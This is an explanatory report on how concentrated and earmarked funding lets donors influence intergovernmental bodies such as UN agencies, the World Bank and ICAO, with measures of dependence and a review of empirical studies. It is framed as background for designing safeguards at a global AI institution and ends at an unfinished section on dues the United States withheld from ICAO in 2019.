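# Funding Concentration and Undue Influence in Intergovernmental Bodies, and Safeguards for a Global AI Institution

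## How intergovernmental bodies are funded and governed

An intergovernmental body is an organisation of member states, usually set up by treaty, for work they prefer to do jointly, such as tracking epidemics or setting aircraft safety standards. It cannot levy taxes, so it relies on mandatory contributions from members, voluntary donations and, in some cases, fees for services. Many of these bodies get much of their income from one state or a few donors. Diplomats and scholars have long worried that such funders also decide, outside the formal rules, what a body works on and whom it appoints. Drafters of any new charter face the same concern, including in artificial intelligence (AI), where states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026.

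### The main organs

Most intergovernmental bodies have a similar structure. Every member state has a seat in an assembly, which meets once a year or less often and makes the most important decisions. A smaller council or executive board, usually elected by the assembly, supervises the work between assembly meetings. A permanent staff, called the secretariat, prepares and carries out the members' decisions under a director-general or secretary-general. Expert committees advise on technical questions.

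The work programme, budget and senior appointments pass through these organs in much the same order everywhere. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the director-general drafts the budget, a board of 34 members reviews it, and the World Health Assembly, in which all member states sit, approves it. The board also nominates a director-general for the Assembly to appoint, and the director-general then appoints the staff. At the United Nations (UN), the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where five states have a veto. UN programmes such as the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) have no assembly of their own. An executive board of 36 states oversees UNDP under the General Assembly's authority.

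The power to draft a programme matters as much as the power to approve it. Members can amend what the secretariat proposes, but they rarely write a programme from nothing, so a funder with influence over the secretariat can shape a decision well before any vote. That influence may extend to scientific advice when the head of the secretariat chooses the advisers. WHO's director-general picks the experts who advise on vaccines, whereas the UN General Assembly itself appoints the committee that advises it on members' dues. Article 100 of the UN Charter prohibits this kind of pressure. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to seek to influence them in their duties.

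### Who controls each kind of money

CEB (2024), the board of the heads of UN organisations, sorts the organisations' income into four types. The first is assessed contributions, or dues, which each member owes under an agreed formula. The second and third are voluntary contributions, or gifts, which the donor either leaves unrestricted or earmarks for a named project, theme or country. The fourth is other income, which comes mostly from services. Dues and unrestricted gifts make up core funding, which a body may spend on anything in its agreed programme.

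*Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* (Tamonan, 2026) uses CEB data to put the UN system's total income at $68.3 billion in 2024, the latest year with system-wide figures.

| Kind of income | 2024, in $ billion | Approximate share of total | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | 13.8 | 20% | All members, through a formula |
| Voluntary, unrestricted | 5.3 | 8% | The donor |
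| Voluntary, earmarked | 41.4 | 61% | The donor |
| Other income | 5.3 | 8% | The customer and the body |

The four amounts add up to about $2.5 billion less than the stated total, so the shares are approximate. The shares also vary greatly within the system. Peacekeeping is funded largely by dues, while core funding made up only 18.8 per cent of contributions to development and humanitarian work in 2023, according to the United Nations (2025).

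Whoever sets the amount of a contribution may have little say over how the body spends it. Dues from all members go into the regular budget. The secretariat proposes how to spend the money and the assembly decides, so a payer's formal control consists of its voice and its vote. Member states can collectively control this budget in great detail. *Financing the United Nations* (Baumann and Haug, 2024) describes budget talks in which they settle even the creation or abolition of mid-level posts. But the regular budget accounted for only about $3 billion of the UN system's $74 billion income in 2022. A large payer can also put pressure on the body by paying late or not at all, though the Charter gives it no right to do so. According to *Cut to the Quick* (Hendra, 2026), the Secretary-General warned in January 2026 of "imminent financial collapse" because of unpaid dues, and the United States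 owed the overwhelming majority of them.

The donor of an unrestricted gift decides whether to give, how much and to which body, but has no formal control over how the money is spent. Baumann and Haug write that such contributions lose their "national identity" once the body has pooled them. For example, UN-Habitat, the UN programme for cities, has an unrestricted fund that pays for priorities its executive board has approved. In 2025 the board approved a budget of $4.7 million for the fund, which took in only $4.0 million, according to UN-Habitat's *Financial report as at 31 December 2025* (2026). Staff posts alone cost $3.7 million. The donors had no say over individual items, but a single donor could have caused or closed the $0.7 million gap by changing how much it gave.

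For earmarked funds, officials of the donor and the secretariat instead negotiate a contract that names the purpose and often the country, the implementing partner and the form of reporting. Weinlich, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Earmarking in the multilateral development system*, identify three features common to all such funds: neither side has a duty to give or accept them, the contributor specifies their purpose, and the regular governing bodies have limited say over their use. The contracts and evaluations are typically not public, so other member states may be unable to check what the secretariat has promised.

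Earmarks vary in how tightly they restrict spending. A grant for one project in one district leaves almost nothing to decide, while a pooled fund for a broad theme leaves a good deal, and several donors share the decisions. The UN office that administers many of these pooled funds describes steering committees in which contributors sit with UN agencies and local stakeholders, but it says little about who prevails when they disagree (MPTFO, 2026). UNDP also receives money from what it calls vertical funds, each devoted to a single field such as climate or health. They supplied $825 million in 2025, including $372 million from the Global Environment Facility. UNDP notes that steering committees govern these funds and that it does not administer them directly, so the spending decisions are made entirely outside its own board.

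In-kind contributions are staff, premises, computing power, data or services that a donor provides in place of money. They have no category of their own in the CEB's list of four. They matter for control because the donor decides what to spend on before the body receives anything. A body could spend $1 million on a laboratory or on ten analysts, but it can't redirect a year's use of a data centre, and the owner may change the terms. A seconded official is on loan from a government or company, which usually keeps paying the salary. The official works inside the secretariat but still depends on the lender for a career at home.

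### From dues to earmarked money

The UN's founders expected dues to fund the organisation, but the 1946 resolution that created the children's fund UNICEF already provided for voluntary funding. In *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, Graham (2024) starts the history of earmarking with two programmes of technical assistance to poorer countries, the Expanded Program of 1949 and the Special Fund of 1958, which later merged to form UNDP. Graham, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argues that most accounts, which start in the 1990s, begin when the change was ending.

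Member states financed both programmes with voluntary contributions, which removed any obligation to pay and gave donor states more influence. The rules still prohibited earmarking, so donors could decide how much to give but not what it was for. Members began changing those rules in the 1960s, because the Netherlands, Sweden and others had offered money for specific purposes and refusing it seemed wasteful. According to Graham, these states meant to add to their unrestricted gifts, not to transfer control over resources from multilateral boards to individual donors. Decades later, donors used the same rules to replace unrestricted gifts with earmarked ones and to constrain the UN's work.

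Baumann and Haug link the later growth of earmarked funding to developed countries' loss of their majority on UN governing bodies. These countries held regular budgets to zero growth and moved money into voluntary channels, where they could fund priorities that would have been hard to get through an assembly with one vote per state. UNDP's income was about 90 per cent core in the 1970s; by 2021 it was 83 per cent earmarked. Baumann and Haug trace the permission to earmark to financial regulations of the 1950s and report that earmarked money had overtaken core funding in development work by the mid-1990s. Graham dates the rule changes to the 1960s and the dominance of earmarked money across the UN to some 40 years later. On either set of dates, the members gave up control through a permissive clause that looked harmless when they adopted it, and this is the most useful point for a drafter.

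Reversing the change has proved difficult. In 2018 member states adopted a Funding Compact, in which donors agreed to give a larger share of their money as core funding and UN agencies agreed to be more transparent and efficient. Graham notes that the core share of voluntary funding has fallen since then. In 2026 the Secretary-General told members that core funding was still well below the agreed targets and that most money remained short-term and tightly earmarked (UN Eastern Caribbean, *Secretary-General Raises Alarm over Funding Gap Facing UN Development System*).

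### Why donors earmark

Political scientists often explain this preference with the principal-agent model, which economists developed to describe relationships like that between a firm's owners and managers. A principal gives a task to an agent, who knows more about the work and may have different aims. The principal can write a stricter contract, monitor the agent or threaten to stop paying. In an intergovernmental body, the secretariat is the agent and the member states form a collective principal, because they must agree before they instruct it. Pooling money therefore dilutes each donor's control. A state that pays a fifth of the UN's regular budget has one vote out of 193, and the secretariat has more freedom to follow its own preferences when governments disagree. A donor that earmarks its money becomes a principal in its own right, with its own contract and reports and the power to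 end the payment.

How much control this restores depends on how much core funding remains. Suppose a health body has $50 million of core money, its members want a fifth of all spending to go to vaccines, and a donor offers another $10 million. If the donation is unrestricted, the budget rises to $60 million and vaccines receive $12 million. If the donor earmarks it all for vaccines, the members can add just $2 million of core money and spend the rest elsewhere, so vaccines still receive $12 million. If the body has only $5 million of core money, its members would want to spend $3 million of the $15 million total on vaccines. But the earmark alone commits $10 million to vaccines, and the members cannot reduce that by moving core money.

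UN development bodies are much closer to the second position. Baumann and Haug observe that core resources mainly keep the administrations running, while programmes rely on earmarked money. The model also fits the timing of the later shift, when donors that could be outvoted looked for another means of influence. It fits the 1960s less well if Graham is right about what the Dutch and the Swedes intended. It can also understate the role of secretariats, since UN agencies have grown used to seeking earmarked grants and help keep the practice going.

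Donors have respectable reasons for earmarking. A minister who must account to parliament for public money can point to a named project and its results more easily than to a share of a general budget. Earmarks may also bring in money that would otherwise go elsewhere, and Graham, a critic of the practice, concedes that a return to core funding would probably shrink the total passing through the UN. Earmarks let donors direct help to a particular emergency, and they allow work to proceed where members cannot agree on priorities. Such disagreement is why the UN's counter-terrorism trust fund receives 91 per cent of its income from voluntary contributions. Individual states decide which parts of the work to pay for, which a supporter of multilateral control would cite as an example of what is wrong with earmarking.

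The case against earmarked funding concerns performance as well as power. *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* (Linnér and Reinsberg, 2026) summarises research by Reinsberg and collaborators, who found that a rise of 30 percentage points in a body's earmarked share was associated with a statistically significant decline in the quality of its systems and management, although headline output could remain stable. In evaluations of thousands of development projects, earmarked projects performed worse on average than core-funded ones and cost more to supervise and report on. In comparisons of matched local areas, UNDP's core funding was associated with measurable gains in human development, but its earmarked funding was not. These are correlations, and donors may earmark most heavily for the hardest places or for agencies they already distrust. Matching areas reduces that problem but does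 not remove it. Separately, MOPAN (2026), a network of states that assesses multilateral organisations, concluded that UNDP had grown stronger but that its funding model, and the incentives it creates, still held back its results.

But poor performance is not evidence of improper influence. A donor may fund an inefficient project that every member wanted, or an excellent one that the board would have refused. Weinlich and colleagues caution that restricted gifts do not always impose the donor's priorities.

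### Undue influence and capture

Undue influence is influence on decisions that comes from control over money or posts and bypasses the body's agreed procedures. An ambassador exerts it by telling a director-general in private that next year's voluntary contribution depends on the appointment of a particular candidate, even if the candidate is well qualified. A large contributor that argues openly for a smaller programme and wins the vote has not exerted undue influence, because it used the agreed procedures. The extra votes of large shareholders at the World Bank are also not improper in themselves, because the members agreed to weighted voting when they joined.

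A donor that earmarks money for one part of the programme is acting within the rules if members have authorised earmarking and approved the work the money supports, although many such choices together may leave the programme lopsided. Earmarking becomes undue influence when the money pays for something the governing body has rejected, or carries conditions that stop the body from doing what its members decided. *Financing the United Nations*, a September 2026 paper from the Center on International Cooperation addressed to the next Secretary-General, recommends that the office refuse such conditions.

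Withholding dues is harder to classify. In the 1980s the General Assembly gave in to American pressure, which included non-payment and threats of it, and began to adopt its budget by consensus, although the Charter requires only a two-thirds majority. The procedure was regular in that the Assembly adopted the change itself. But the Charter obliges members to pay their dues, and they may not use them to bargain, so the pressure was undue. A state that gives notice that it will reduce a voluntary contribution breaks no such obligation, and whether its influence is undue depends on what it asks for in return and from whom.

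Capture is a lasting condition in which a body's decisions mainly serve one state or interest group instead of its mandate. One improper appointment does not amount to capture, and a body can suffer repeated undue influence on one subject while serving its members well on the rest. Capture does not require a dominant donor, because an industry that supplies most of a committee's experts might achieve it without paying any dues. Both definitions are hardest to apply when nobody makes a demand. A programme manager who drops a proposal because the main funder would dislike it has let money determine the decision outside the agreed procedure, yet there is no threat, contract or vote to show it.

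## Measuring dependence and testing whether it has changed decisions

A body's accounts show how far it depends on one funder, but not whether the funder has changed its decisions. Judging that requires an estimate of what the body would have decided without the funder's influence. A diagnosis should therefore treat the two questions separately and start with dependence, which is easier to measure. Heavy dependence gives a funder the opportunity to exert undue influence, but it is not evidence that the funder has done so.

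### Measuring dependence

The simplest measure is the largest funder's share of total income. The number of funders that together supply half the income shows whether a few others could make up for a departure. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration in markets, is the sum of the squares of all funders' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is close to 0 when there are many small funders and 1 when one funder pays for everything. Squaring each funder's share gives large funders extra weight. The last measure is the earmarked share of total income.

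A hypothetical body has an income of $100 million, of which $40 million is dues and $60 million is voluntary contributions. State A pays 22 per cent of the dues, the most the body's rules allow, and gives half of the voluntary contributions. Two other states are sizeable funders, and 20 small ones pay equal amounts.

| Funder | Dues, $ million | Voluntary, $ million | Total, $ million | Share of income, squared |
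|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 8.8 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 0.1505 |
| State B | 6.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 0.0225 |
| State C | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 0.0100 |
| 20 others together | 21.2 | 15.0 | 36.2 | 0.0066 |
| All funders | 40.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 0.1896 |

State A supplies 38.8 per cent of the income although the ceiling caps its dues at 22 per cent. Under the scale of assessments alone, it takes five states to supply half the dues, and the Herfindahl index is 0.095. On total income, two states supply more than half, and the index is 0.190. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, which is about five for total income and ten for dues. Even if the ceiling were halved to 11 per cent and other members made up the difference, State A would still supply 34.4 per cent of the income.

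Suppose donors earmark $50 million of the voluntary money, including $27 million of State A's $30 million. The earmarked share is then 50 per cent. State A supplies 54 per cent of the earmarked money but only 23.6 per cent of the core funding, so its departure would leave most of the core budget in place but more than half of the earmarked work unfunded. Calculating a funder's share of each kind of money separately is useful because its share of the total does not show this difference.

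Published figures for the earmarked share of funding depend heavily on the denominator. Namira Samir, a development economist writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the share at 81 per cent for UN agencies, while earmarked money makes up about 61 per cent of the UN system's total income. The two figures are compatible if the higher one covers only contributions to development and humanitarian work, of which less than a fifth is core funding. The earmarked share can also rise without a fall in core funding. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, calculate that earmarked money grew from almost nothing in 1990 to about half of wealthy donors' contributions to development bodies in 2020, while core contributions remained largely stable.

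A few accounting choices can change the result. All the ministries and agencies of one state should count as one funder. The calculation should use dues received, not dues owed, since a large payer in arrears supplies less than its assessed share. Heinzel and colleagues treat money that reaches a body through an intermediary, such as the Global Environment Facility, as earmarked because the recipient has little control over it. In-kind contributions need a separate line with an estimated value. If State A also lent the invented body a data centre worth $20 million a year, its share of all resources would rise to 49 per cent.

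Samir argues that concentration is a deeper problem than earmarking. Four donors, the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, supply almost half the funding of more than 200 multilateral organisations, and a body that persuaded them to lift every earmark would still be exposed to their domestic politics. Samir cites the American withdrawal from UN Women in 2026 as an example. Earmarking and concentration are distinct risks, and a charter has to guard against both. If thirty equal donors earmark nearly everything, the members have little control over the programme, but no single state can threaten the body's survival. A body that receives 60 per cent of its income from one state, with no earmarks, has full formal control over its spending but could lose most of its income next year.

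### Testing for influence

The most direct test compares decisions before and after a change in funding. Suppose a new government in State A cuts its gift from $30 million to $10 million to save money at home. In the three years before the cut, the invented body's board approved 18 of 20 projects that State A supported and 12 of 20 similar projects on which it took no position. In the three years after, it approved 15 of 20 and 12 of 20. State A's advantage fell from 30 percentage points to 15, as one would expect if the money had bought part of it. If both approval rates had fallen by 15 points, the smaller budget would have been a more likely explanation, which is why the test needs a comparison group. The reason for the cut also matters. If State A had reduced its gift because it was already losing arguments on the board, the board's decisions would have caused the cut, rather than the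 reverse. Even if the cut had nothing to do with the board, a difference of three projects could be due to chance.

Another test compares the priorities that members approved with the money each received, as shown in the accounts. If the invented body's members approve $25 million for each of four programmes, but the one State A favours receives $35 million and the other three share $65 million, the favoured programme has 140 per cent of its approved budget and the others average 87 per cent. The data exist for some bodies. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) compiled donors' contributions to WHO for 2010–21 from the organisation's own documents. Such a gap shows that money has changed what the body does, but it does not show undue influence if the members authorised earmarking and could have moved core funding to compensate. Repeated gaps are more worrying if the members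 have complained about them and failed to close them.

An evaluator can also look for decisions that went against the funder. The evaluator lists contested decisions on which the funder stated a position in advance, counts how often it got its way, and makes the same count for other members. If State A succeeds in 70 per cent of such cases and the average member in 65 per cent, the gap is only weak evidence of undue influence. A long record of defeats on matters the funder cared about is good evidence against capture. The result can depend on the period examined, however. Carnegie and Clark (2020) studied reforms at the World Bank between 1944 and 2018 and found that they tended to favour the allies of major stakeholders in normal times. When the Bank was performing poorly, it made concessions to other countries, which Carnegie and Clark explain as an attempt to prevent unrest or departures.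 An evaluator who examined only a crisis would therefore underestimate the influence of the powerful members.

### Why the tests can mislead

Donors tend to fund bodies that already agree with them. Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, note that governments expect to lose some control when they give money to an international organisation, so they support those closest to their own strategic goals. A correlation between a state's funding and decisions it likes would therefore exist even if nobody on the staff knew who the donors were. Timing helps to distinguish this from donor influence, since agreement that came before the money cannot be a result of it. Researchers also look for an instrumental variable, something that changes the funding and can affect the outcome only through it, but good ones are rare.

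The opposite error is to conclude from a lack of recorded conflict that there was no influence. Votes are poor evidence of what a board would have refused, because a secretariat that wants its proposals approved will not submit those it expects to fail. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter, Cormier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 board meeting at which the World Bank's directors approved more than two dozen loans without discussion, on the basis that nobody had objected. A count of votes at that meeting would show no disagreement, whether the staff had followed their own judgement or guessed what the largest shareholder wanted.

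Influence may also come from someone other than the funder. *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending* (Malik and Stone, 2018) found that the Bank was more likely to release money that a project's performance did not justify when large multinational companies were contractors on the project or had invested in the country. The same projects received inflated evaluations. The pattern held only for companies with headquarters in the United States or Japan, so a study that looked only at governments might have mistaken lobbying by firms for pressure from their home states. The inflated evaluations also show that an organisation's ratings of its own projects are an imperfect measure of quality, which matters for some research on earmarking.

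### Earmarking, performance and staff

*Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, 2023) makes the broadest comparison of organisations. It draws on 64 assessments of 32 bodies, carried out between 2009 and 2021 by MOPAN, the network of donor states. From these it derives a score for process performance, which covers a body's planning, management, partnerships and monitoring, and a score for outcome performance, which covers whether its work was relevant, efficient and lasting. It then compares both scores with the share of each body's funding that was earmarked, using the 46 assessments with complete data.

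An earmarked share 30 percentage points higher was associated with a process score 0.397 lower, more than a third of a standard deviation. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.133 to 0.660, so the true association could be as small as about a third of the central estimate or about two-thirds larger. If earmarking causes the difference, the model predicts that cutting the World Food Programme's earmarked share from 91.9 to 61.9 per cent would raise its process score from −0.581 to −0.188, still below the average of zero.

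Reinsberg and Siauwijaya found no significant relationship between earmarking and outcome performance. They suggest that the sample may be too small to detect one, or that outcomes depend too much on what recipient countries do. Process and outcome scores can also differ sharply. The International Organization for Migration was among the worst performers on process and among the best on outcomes, and the reverse was true of the Asian Development Bank. The study therefore does not prove that earmarking makes organisations fail.

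Donors may earmark more because they already distrust an organisation. To account for this, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya used competition from organisations doing similar work as an instrumental variable, reasoning that donors can more easily impose conditions on a body they could replace. The estimate remained negative but lost statistical significance in the version with the most controls. Competition may also affect management directly, for example by drawing away good staff. The result is therefore at best suggestive evidence of causation.

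Comparing projects within the same organisation removes some of these problems. Heinzel and colleagues compared earmarked with core-funded projects among 7,571 that five development lenders approved between 1990 and 2020, controlling for country, sector and year. Evaluators had rated the lender's own work on each project, and the researchers converted these ratings to a common scale from 1 to 6. Earmarked projects scored about 0.06 lower on average, equivalent to losing one grade in roughly one project out of sixteen. The difference was statistically significant at the World Bank and the African Development Bank but not at the other three lenders, including the International Fund for Agricultural Development, where earmarked projects scored higher.

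The effect on costs was larger. Across about 3,100 World Bank projects, earmarked projects cost around 1.5 times as much to supervise as the others. Heinzel and colleagues attribute both results to the administrative burden of separate fundraising and reporting. This is plausible given a UN review, cited by Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, which found that WHO produced 3,000 interim and final reports for individual donors in 2016.

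As in the comparison of organisations, earmarking had no corresponding effect on whether projects achieved their objectives. The lower ratings concern how well the lender designed and supervised the work. The instrumental-variable estimate for the World Bank was about seven times the ordinary one, a gap large enough to raise doubts about whether the instrument isolates the effect of earmarking. The ordinary estimate, 0.06 of a grade, is more believable. The supervision costs support the trade-off between control and performance in the paper's title, but it would be hard to persuade a donor to give up control for such a small improvement in ratings.

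Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, followed finances and personnel in 15 UN agencies over time. More voluntary money led to more staff. But when an agency came to depend on voluntary contributions for a larger share of its income, the proportion of its staff with permanent contracts fell in the following years. Ege and Bauer interpret this as a response to financial insecurity, since an agency that may lose a grant next year is reluctant to make a permanent appointment.

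Of the cross-agency studies, this one comes closest to showing a mechanism for undue influence. An official whose contract ends with a donor's grant has more reason to avoid offending that donor than a colleague with a permanent post. But the study measured only contracts and did not test whether officials on short contracts made different decisions. A MOPAN review of UN Women also linked earmarked funds to heavy use of short-term appointments, but it focused on continuity and the risk of burnout.

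### American influence at the World Bank

Research on the World Bank comes closer to measuring influence because it examines decisions. Each loan the Bank makes to a government has an amount, a date and often a list of conditions, which researchers can compare across countries. If the United States, the largest shareholder, has undue influence, countries that matter to it should receive better terms than others with similar economies.

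One way to test whether dependence on a funder has changed decisions is to look at the UN Security Council, where ten countries at a time serve two-year terms as temporary members. Winning a seat makes a country's vote more valuable to the United States but does not make the country poorer or its projects better. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) used data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary members received more World Bank projects, even after accounting for economic and political differences. It found no effect on the size of the loans. A companion study by Dreher, Klasen and colleagues (2010) found that such politically motivated projects were of lower quality only where the recipient was already economically vulnerable, as when it had high short-term debt.

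Clark and Dolan studied the policy reforms that governments must carry out to obtain budget support, using data on loans from 2005 to October 2018. They compared the number of these conditions on each loan with how far the borrower's votes in the UN General Assembly differed from those of the United States. A one-standard-deviation increase in this distance was associated with about 5 per cent more conditions. Moving from the closest to the most distant position implied 30 per cent more conditions, across about 60 per cent more policy areas. On a loan that would otherwise have eight conditions, the 30 per cent increase means two or three extra.

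Countries that received more American aid did not get fewer conditions, and neither did temporary members of the Security Council, members of the Bank's own board or countries with close European ties. The main result also weakened when Clark and Dolan dropped all loans with missing information, which removed more than 40 per cent of the sample. Voting distance still predicted the number of policy areas but no longer the number of conditions.

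Because there was no Security Council effect, Clark and Dolan doubted that governments were trading votes for easier loans. They interviewed current and former Bank officials, none of whom could recall a request to soften conditions. They argue that staff design loans to suit the United States without being asked. Staff may do so deliberately, because donors refill the Bank's fund for the poorest countries every three years and Congress has a say over the American share. Or they may share an American view of good policy, which is plausible because the Bank is in Washington and about a quarter of its staff were US citizens. Only the first explanation involves money, and the statistics cannot separate it from the second.

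Winter and colleagues argue that the number of conditions, the measure this work relies on, is a poor guide to how demanding a loan is. A 2017 loan to Serbia had one condition, but it required public tenders for at least 20 companies awaiting privatisation. A 2014 loan to Argentina had more than 60, many as vague as making progress on a regulatory framework. Winter and colleagues therefore scored the text of 3,641 loan agreements from 1995 to 2021. They chose strict words, such as "enact" and "privatize", and lenient ones, such as "facilitate" and "foster", and used a language model to place other words between them based on the contexts in which they appeared. They then added up the scores for each loan.

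On this measure, closeness to the United States made no significant difference, and neither did closeness to the five largest shareholders as a group or a seat on the Security Council. Strictness varied instead with the Bank's internal concerns. Larger loans had stricter conditions, while loans approved in the last quarter of the Bank's financial year, when staff were under pressure to finish them, had more lenient ones. But when Winter and colleagues used the number of conditions as the outcome, they found, as earlier studies had, that countries close to the United States received fewer. These countries thus seem to receive shorter lists of conditions that are no easier overall.

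Clark and Dolan compared the most frequent words and reported that the wording was softer for American friends too. The later study by Winter and colleagues is more convincing on this point because it scores whole sentences and controls for other differences between borrowers. It still cannot rule out occasional interventions, and they do not claim that it does. An average across thousands of loans could easily miss a few cases in which the United States cared a great deal.

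### What the studies jointly establish

There is fairly strong evidence that earmarking raises administrative costs. Studies of projects, organisations and staff contracts all support this using different data, although Reinsberg is an author of two of them. The evidence that earmarking harms management is weaker, and neither of those two studies found that it worsened results. At the World Bank, political closeness to the largest shareholder is associated with some decisions, such as the number of projects and conditions, but not with the size of loans or the strictness of their terms. The answer depends largely on the measure, so an evaluator should choose several measures before looking at the data and report even those that show no effect.

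None of these studies shows how much influence a funder gains by providing a given share of income. The cross-agency research compares different funding arrangements but measures performance or contracts. The World Bank research does measure decisions, but it examines how they change with the borrower's politics, not with the funder's contribution. American power at the Bank also comes from votes, the Bank's location in Washington and the custom that an American leads it, and the studies do not separate the effects of these from the effect of money. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to a body that makes no loans, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, where the relevant decisions would be about safety standards and audits.

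There is therefore no empirical threshold at which dependence becomes dangerous. State A's 38.8 per cent would justify a closer look at the invented body's decisions and at who drafted them, but the body's members cannot learn from the research whether 30 per cent would be safe. If they write a limit into the charter, they will have to base it on how large a loss the body could survive, which they can calculate, and on how much pressure they are willing to risk.

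## The International Civil Aviation Organization as a test case

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency in Montreal that sets technical standards for international flights. It makes no loans for researchers to compare, but it publishes detailed accounts. Its largest contributor, the United States, withheld dues in 2019 and warned in 2025 that its funding came with expectations. Critics have also accused a Chinese secretary general and the airline industry of steering ICAO's work, although neither China nor the industry paid the largest share. ICAO is therefore a good case for comparing influence through money with influence through posts, expertise and access.

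### How ICAO makes standards

Fifty-two countries signed ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, in 1944, and 193 states now belong. An Assembly of all members normally meets every three years to approve the budget and elect the Council, which governs the organisation between sessions. The Council elects its own president and appoints the secretary general. Each Council member has one vote, and no state has a veto.

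A new standard usually starts in a panel of specialists whom governments and industry bodies nominate. The panel's draft goes to the Air Navigation Commission, the "highest technical body" according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes extraordinary assembly* (2026). The Commission reviews the draft, asks member states for comments and sends a final text to the Council. The Council needs a two-thirds majority to adopt the standard, which then takes effect unless most member states register their disapproval. ICAO cannot enforce the standard, but a state that does not comply must notify ICAO of the difference, and other states may then refuse to recognise its aircraft certificates. Environmental standards go through the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection instead. Governments nominate its members, and airlines, manufacturers and environmental groups attend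 as observers.

A state that wants to shape a standard can do most of its work before the Council votes, through the experts it nominates and the staff it lends. Dues carry no formal weight at any of these stages, and they do not guarantee a Council seat. The Assembly elects Council members in three groups: states of chief importance in air transport, states that provide the most navigation facilities, and states that ensure each region is represented. The largest payers usually qualify for the first group because they have heavy air traffic, but they must still be elected, and Russia lost its seat in 2022.

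Council votes have recently become less proportional to dues. A 2016 protocol raised the number of Council seats from 36 to 40, and a parallel one enlarged the Air Navigation Commission from 19 members to 21. Both took effect only when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify them, according to CAPA's *ICAO to elect four additional Council member states in Nov-2026* (2026). In November 2026 the new seats went to Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye (Gibertini, *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*, 2026). These four states now hold a tenth of the Council's votes and together pay 2.4 per cent of the dues under the draft scale for 2026–28, while the United States has one vote and pays more than a fifth.

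### Who pays and who lends staff

ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028* (2025) provides for spending of 376.6 million Canadian dollars (about US$275 million) over three years. Members' dues supply 88.9 per cent of this, and most of the rest comes from sales of publications, training and other services. This regular budget pays for the work on standards, ICAO's central task, so members collectively control far more of the money for that task than they do at most UN development bodies.

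Dues made up only 38 per cent of ICAO's total revenue in 2025, which was CAD 340.7 million according to its *Financial Statements and Reports of the External Auditor* (2026). That total includes payments from governments for projects ICAO runs for them, such as airport and air traffic improvements. The regular budget is the better base for studying influence over standards, but the secretariat has a stake in the larger figure because it earns fees from the projects.

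ICAO sets each member's dues by a formula that gives three-quarters of the weight to national income, adjusted for income per person, and one-quarter to the capacity of the country's scheduled airlines, with international flights counting three times as much as domestic ones. Each member's share is at least 0.06 per cent and, in principle, at most 25 per cent. The shares below come from ICAO's *2026年、2027年、2028年分摊比额草案* (2025), which gives the draft scale that the Council put to the 2025 Assembly and lists the earlier scales.

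| Share of dues, per cent | 2017–19 | 2020–22 | 2023–25 | 2026–28 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.24 | 20.50 | 21.70 | 21.69 |
| China | 7.95 | 11.39 | 13.71 | 16.55 |
| Japan | 7.50 | 6.64 | 6.26 | 5.25 |
| Germany | 5.48 | 5.08 | 4.78 | 4.68 |

China's share has more than doubled in under a decade, while the American share has barely moved. The number of states needed to supply half the dues falls from seven in 2017–19 to five under the draft scale. The Herfindahl index rises from about 0.066 to 0.086, equivalent to going from 15 equal payers to 12. This is moderate concentration, and the increase comes entirely from China, the second-largest payer. The 25 per cent ceiling currently has no effect because no state reaches it.

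Gifts and loans change the ranking. The table shows what five states actually provided in 2025.

| CAD million, 2025 | Dues received | Voluntary cash | Loaned staff | Premises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 27.9 |
| China | 17.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | – | 20.6 |
| United States | 13.7 | – | 2.5 | – | 16.2 |
| France | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| United Kingdom | 4.7 | 2.9 | – | – | 7.6 |

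Canada comes first because it provides the headquarters. The United States comes third because it had paid only half of its CAD 27.4 million in dues by the end of the year; full payment would have put it first. Providing the premises gives Canada no obvious say over the content of a standard. Loaned staff cost far less but may matter more. Of the CAD 14.9 million of loaned staff time in 2025, CAD 9.2 million went to safety and air navigation, equal to 13 per cent of regular budget spending in that area. The United States and China each supplied about a sixth of the loaned staff.

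According to ICAO's *Report on Resource Mobilization and Voluntary Funds* (2022), the United States gave CAD 6.9 million in voluntary cash in 2019–21 and China gave CAD 6.4 million, together about half of the CAD 26.1 million total. China also lent staff worth CAD 6.0 million, a quarter of the total and more than twice the CAD 2.6 million lent by the United States. About CAD 2.4 million of the Chinese loans went to central support functions rather than a technical field. By 2025 the United States gave no voluntary cash, but its loans of staff had nearly tripled from the yearly average for 2019–21. China's loans of staff had grown slightly, while its cash gifts had fallen by more than half. The pandemic makes the earlier years a poor baseline, but both governments kept lending staff while giving less money.

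ICAO would like donations that it can spend more flexibly. In 2025 the Council created a Strategic Fund with a target of CAD 10.5 million over three years. Members may contribute in proportion to their dues but may not earmark the money, and a state that gives nothing does not fall into arrears. It is uncertain whether members will give if they cannot choose the purpose. Aviation Business Journal's *ICAO's 42nd Assembly Records High Participation* (2025) listed 13 states, the European Union, Airbus and Boeing as donors at a pledging event that year. The list included neither of the two members that pay the most in dues.

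### The dues withheld in 2019

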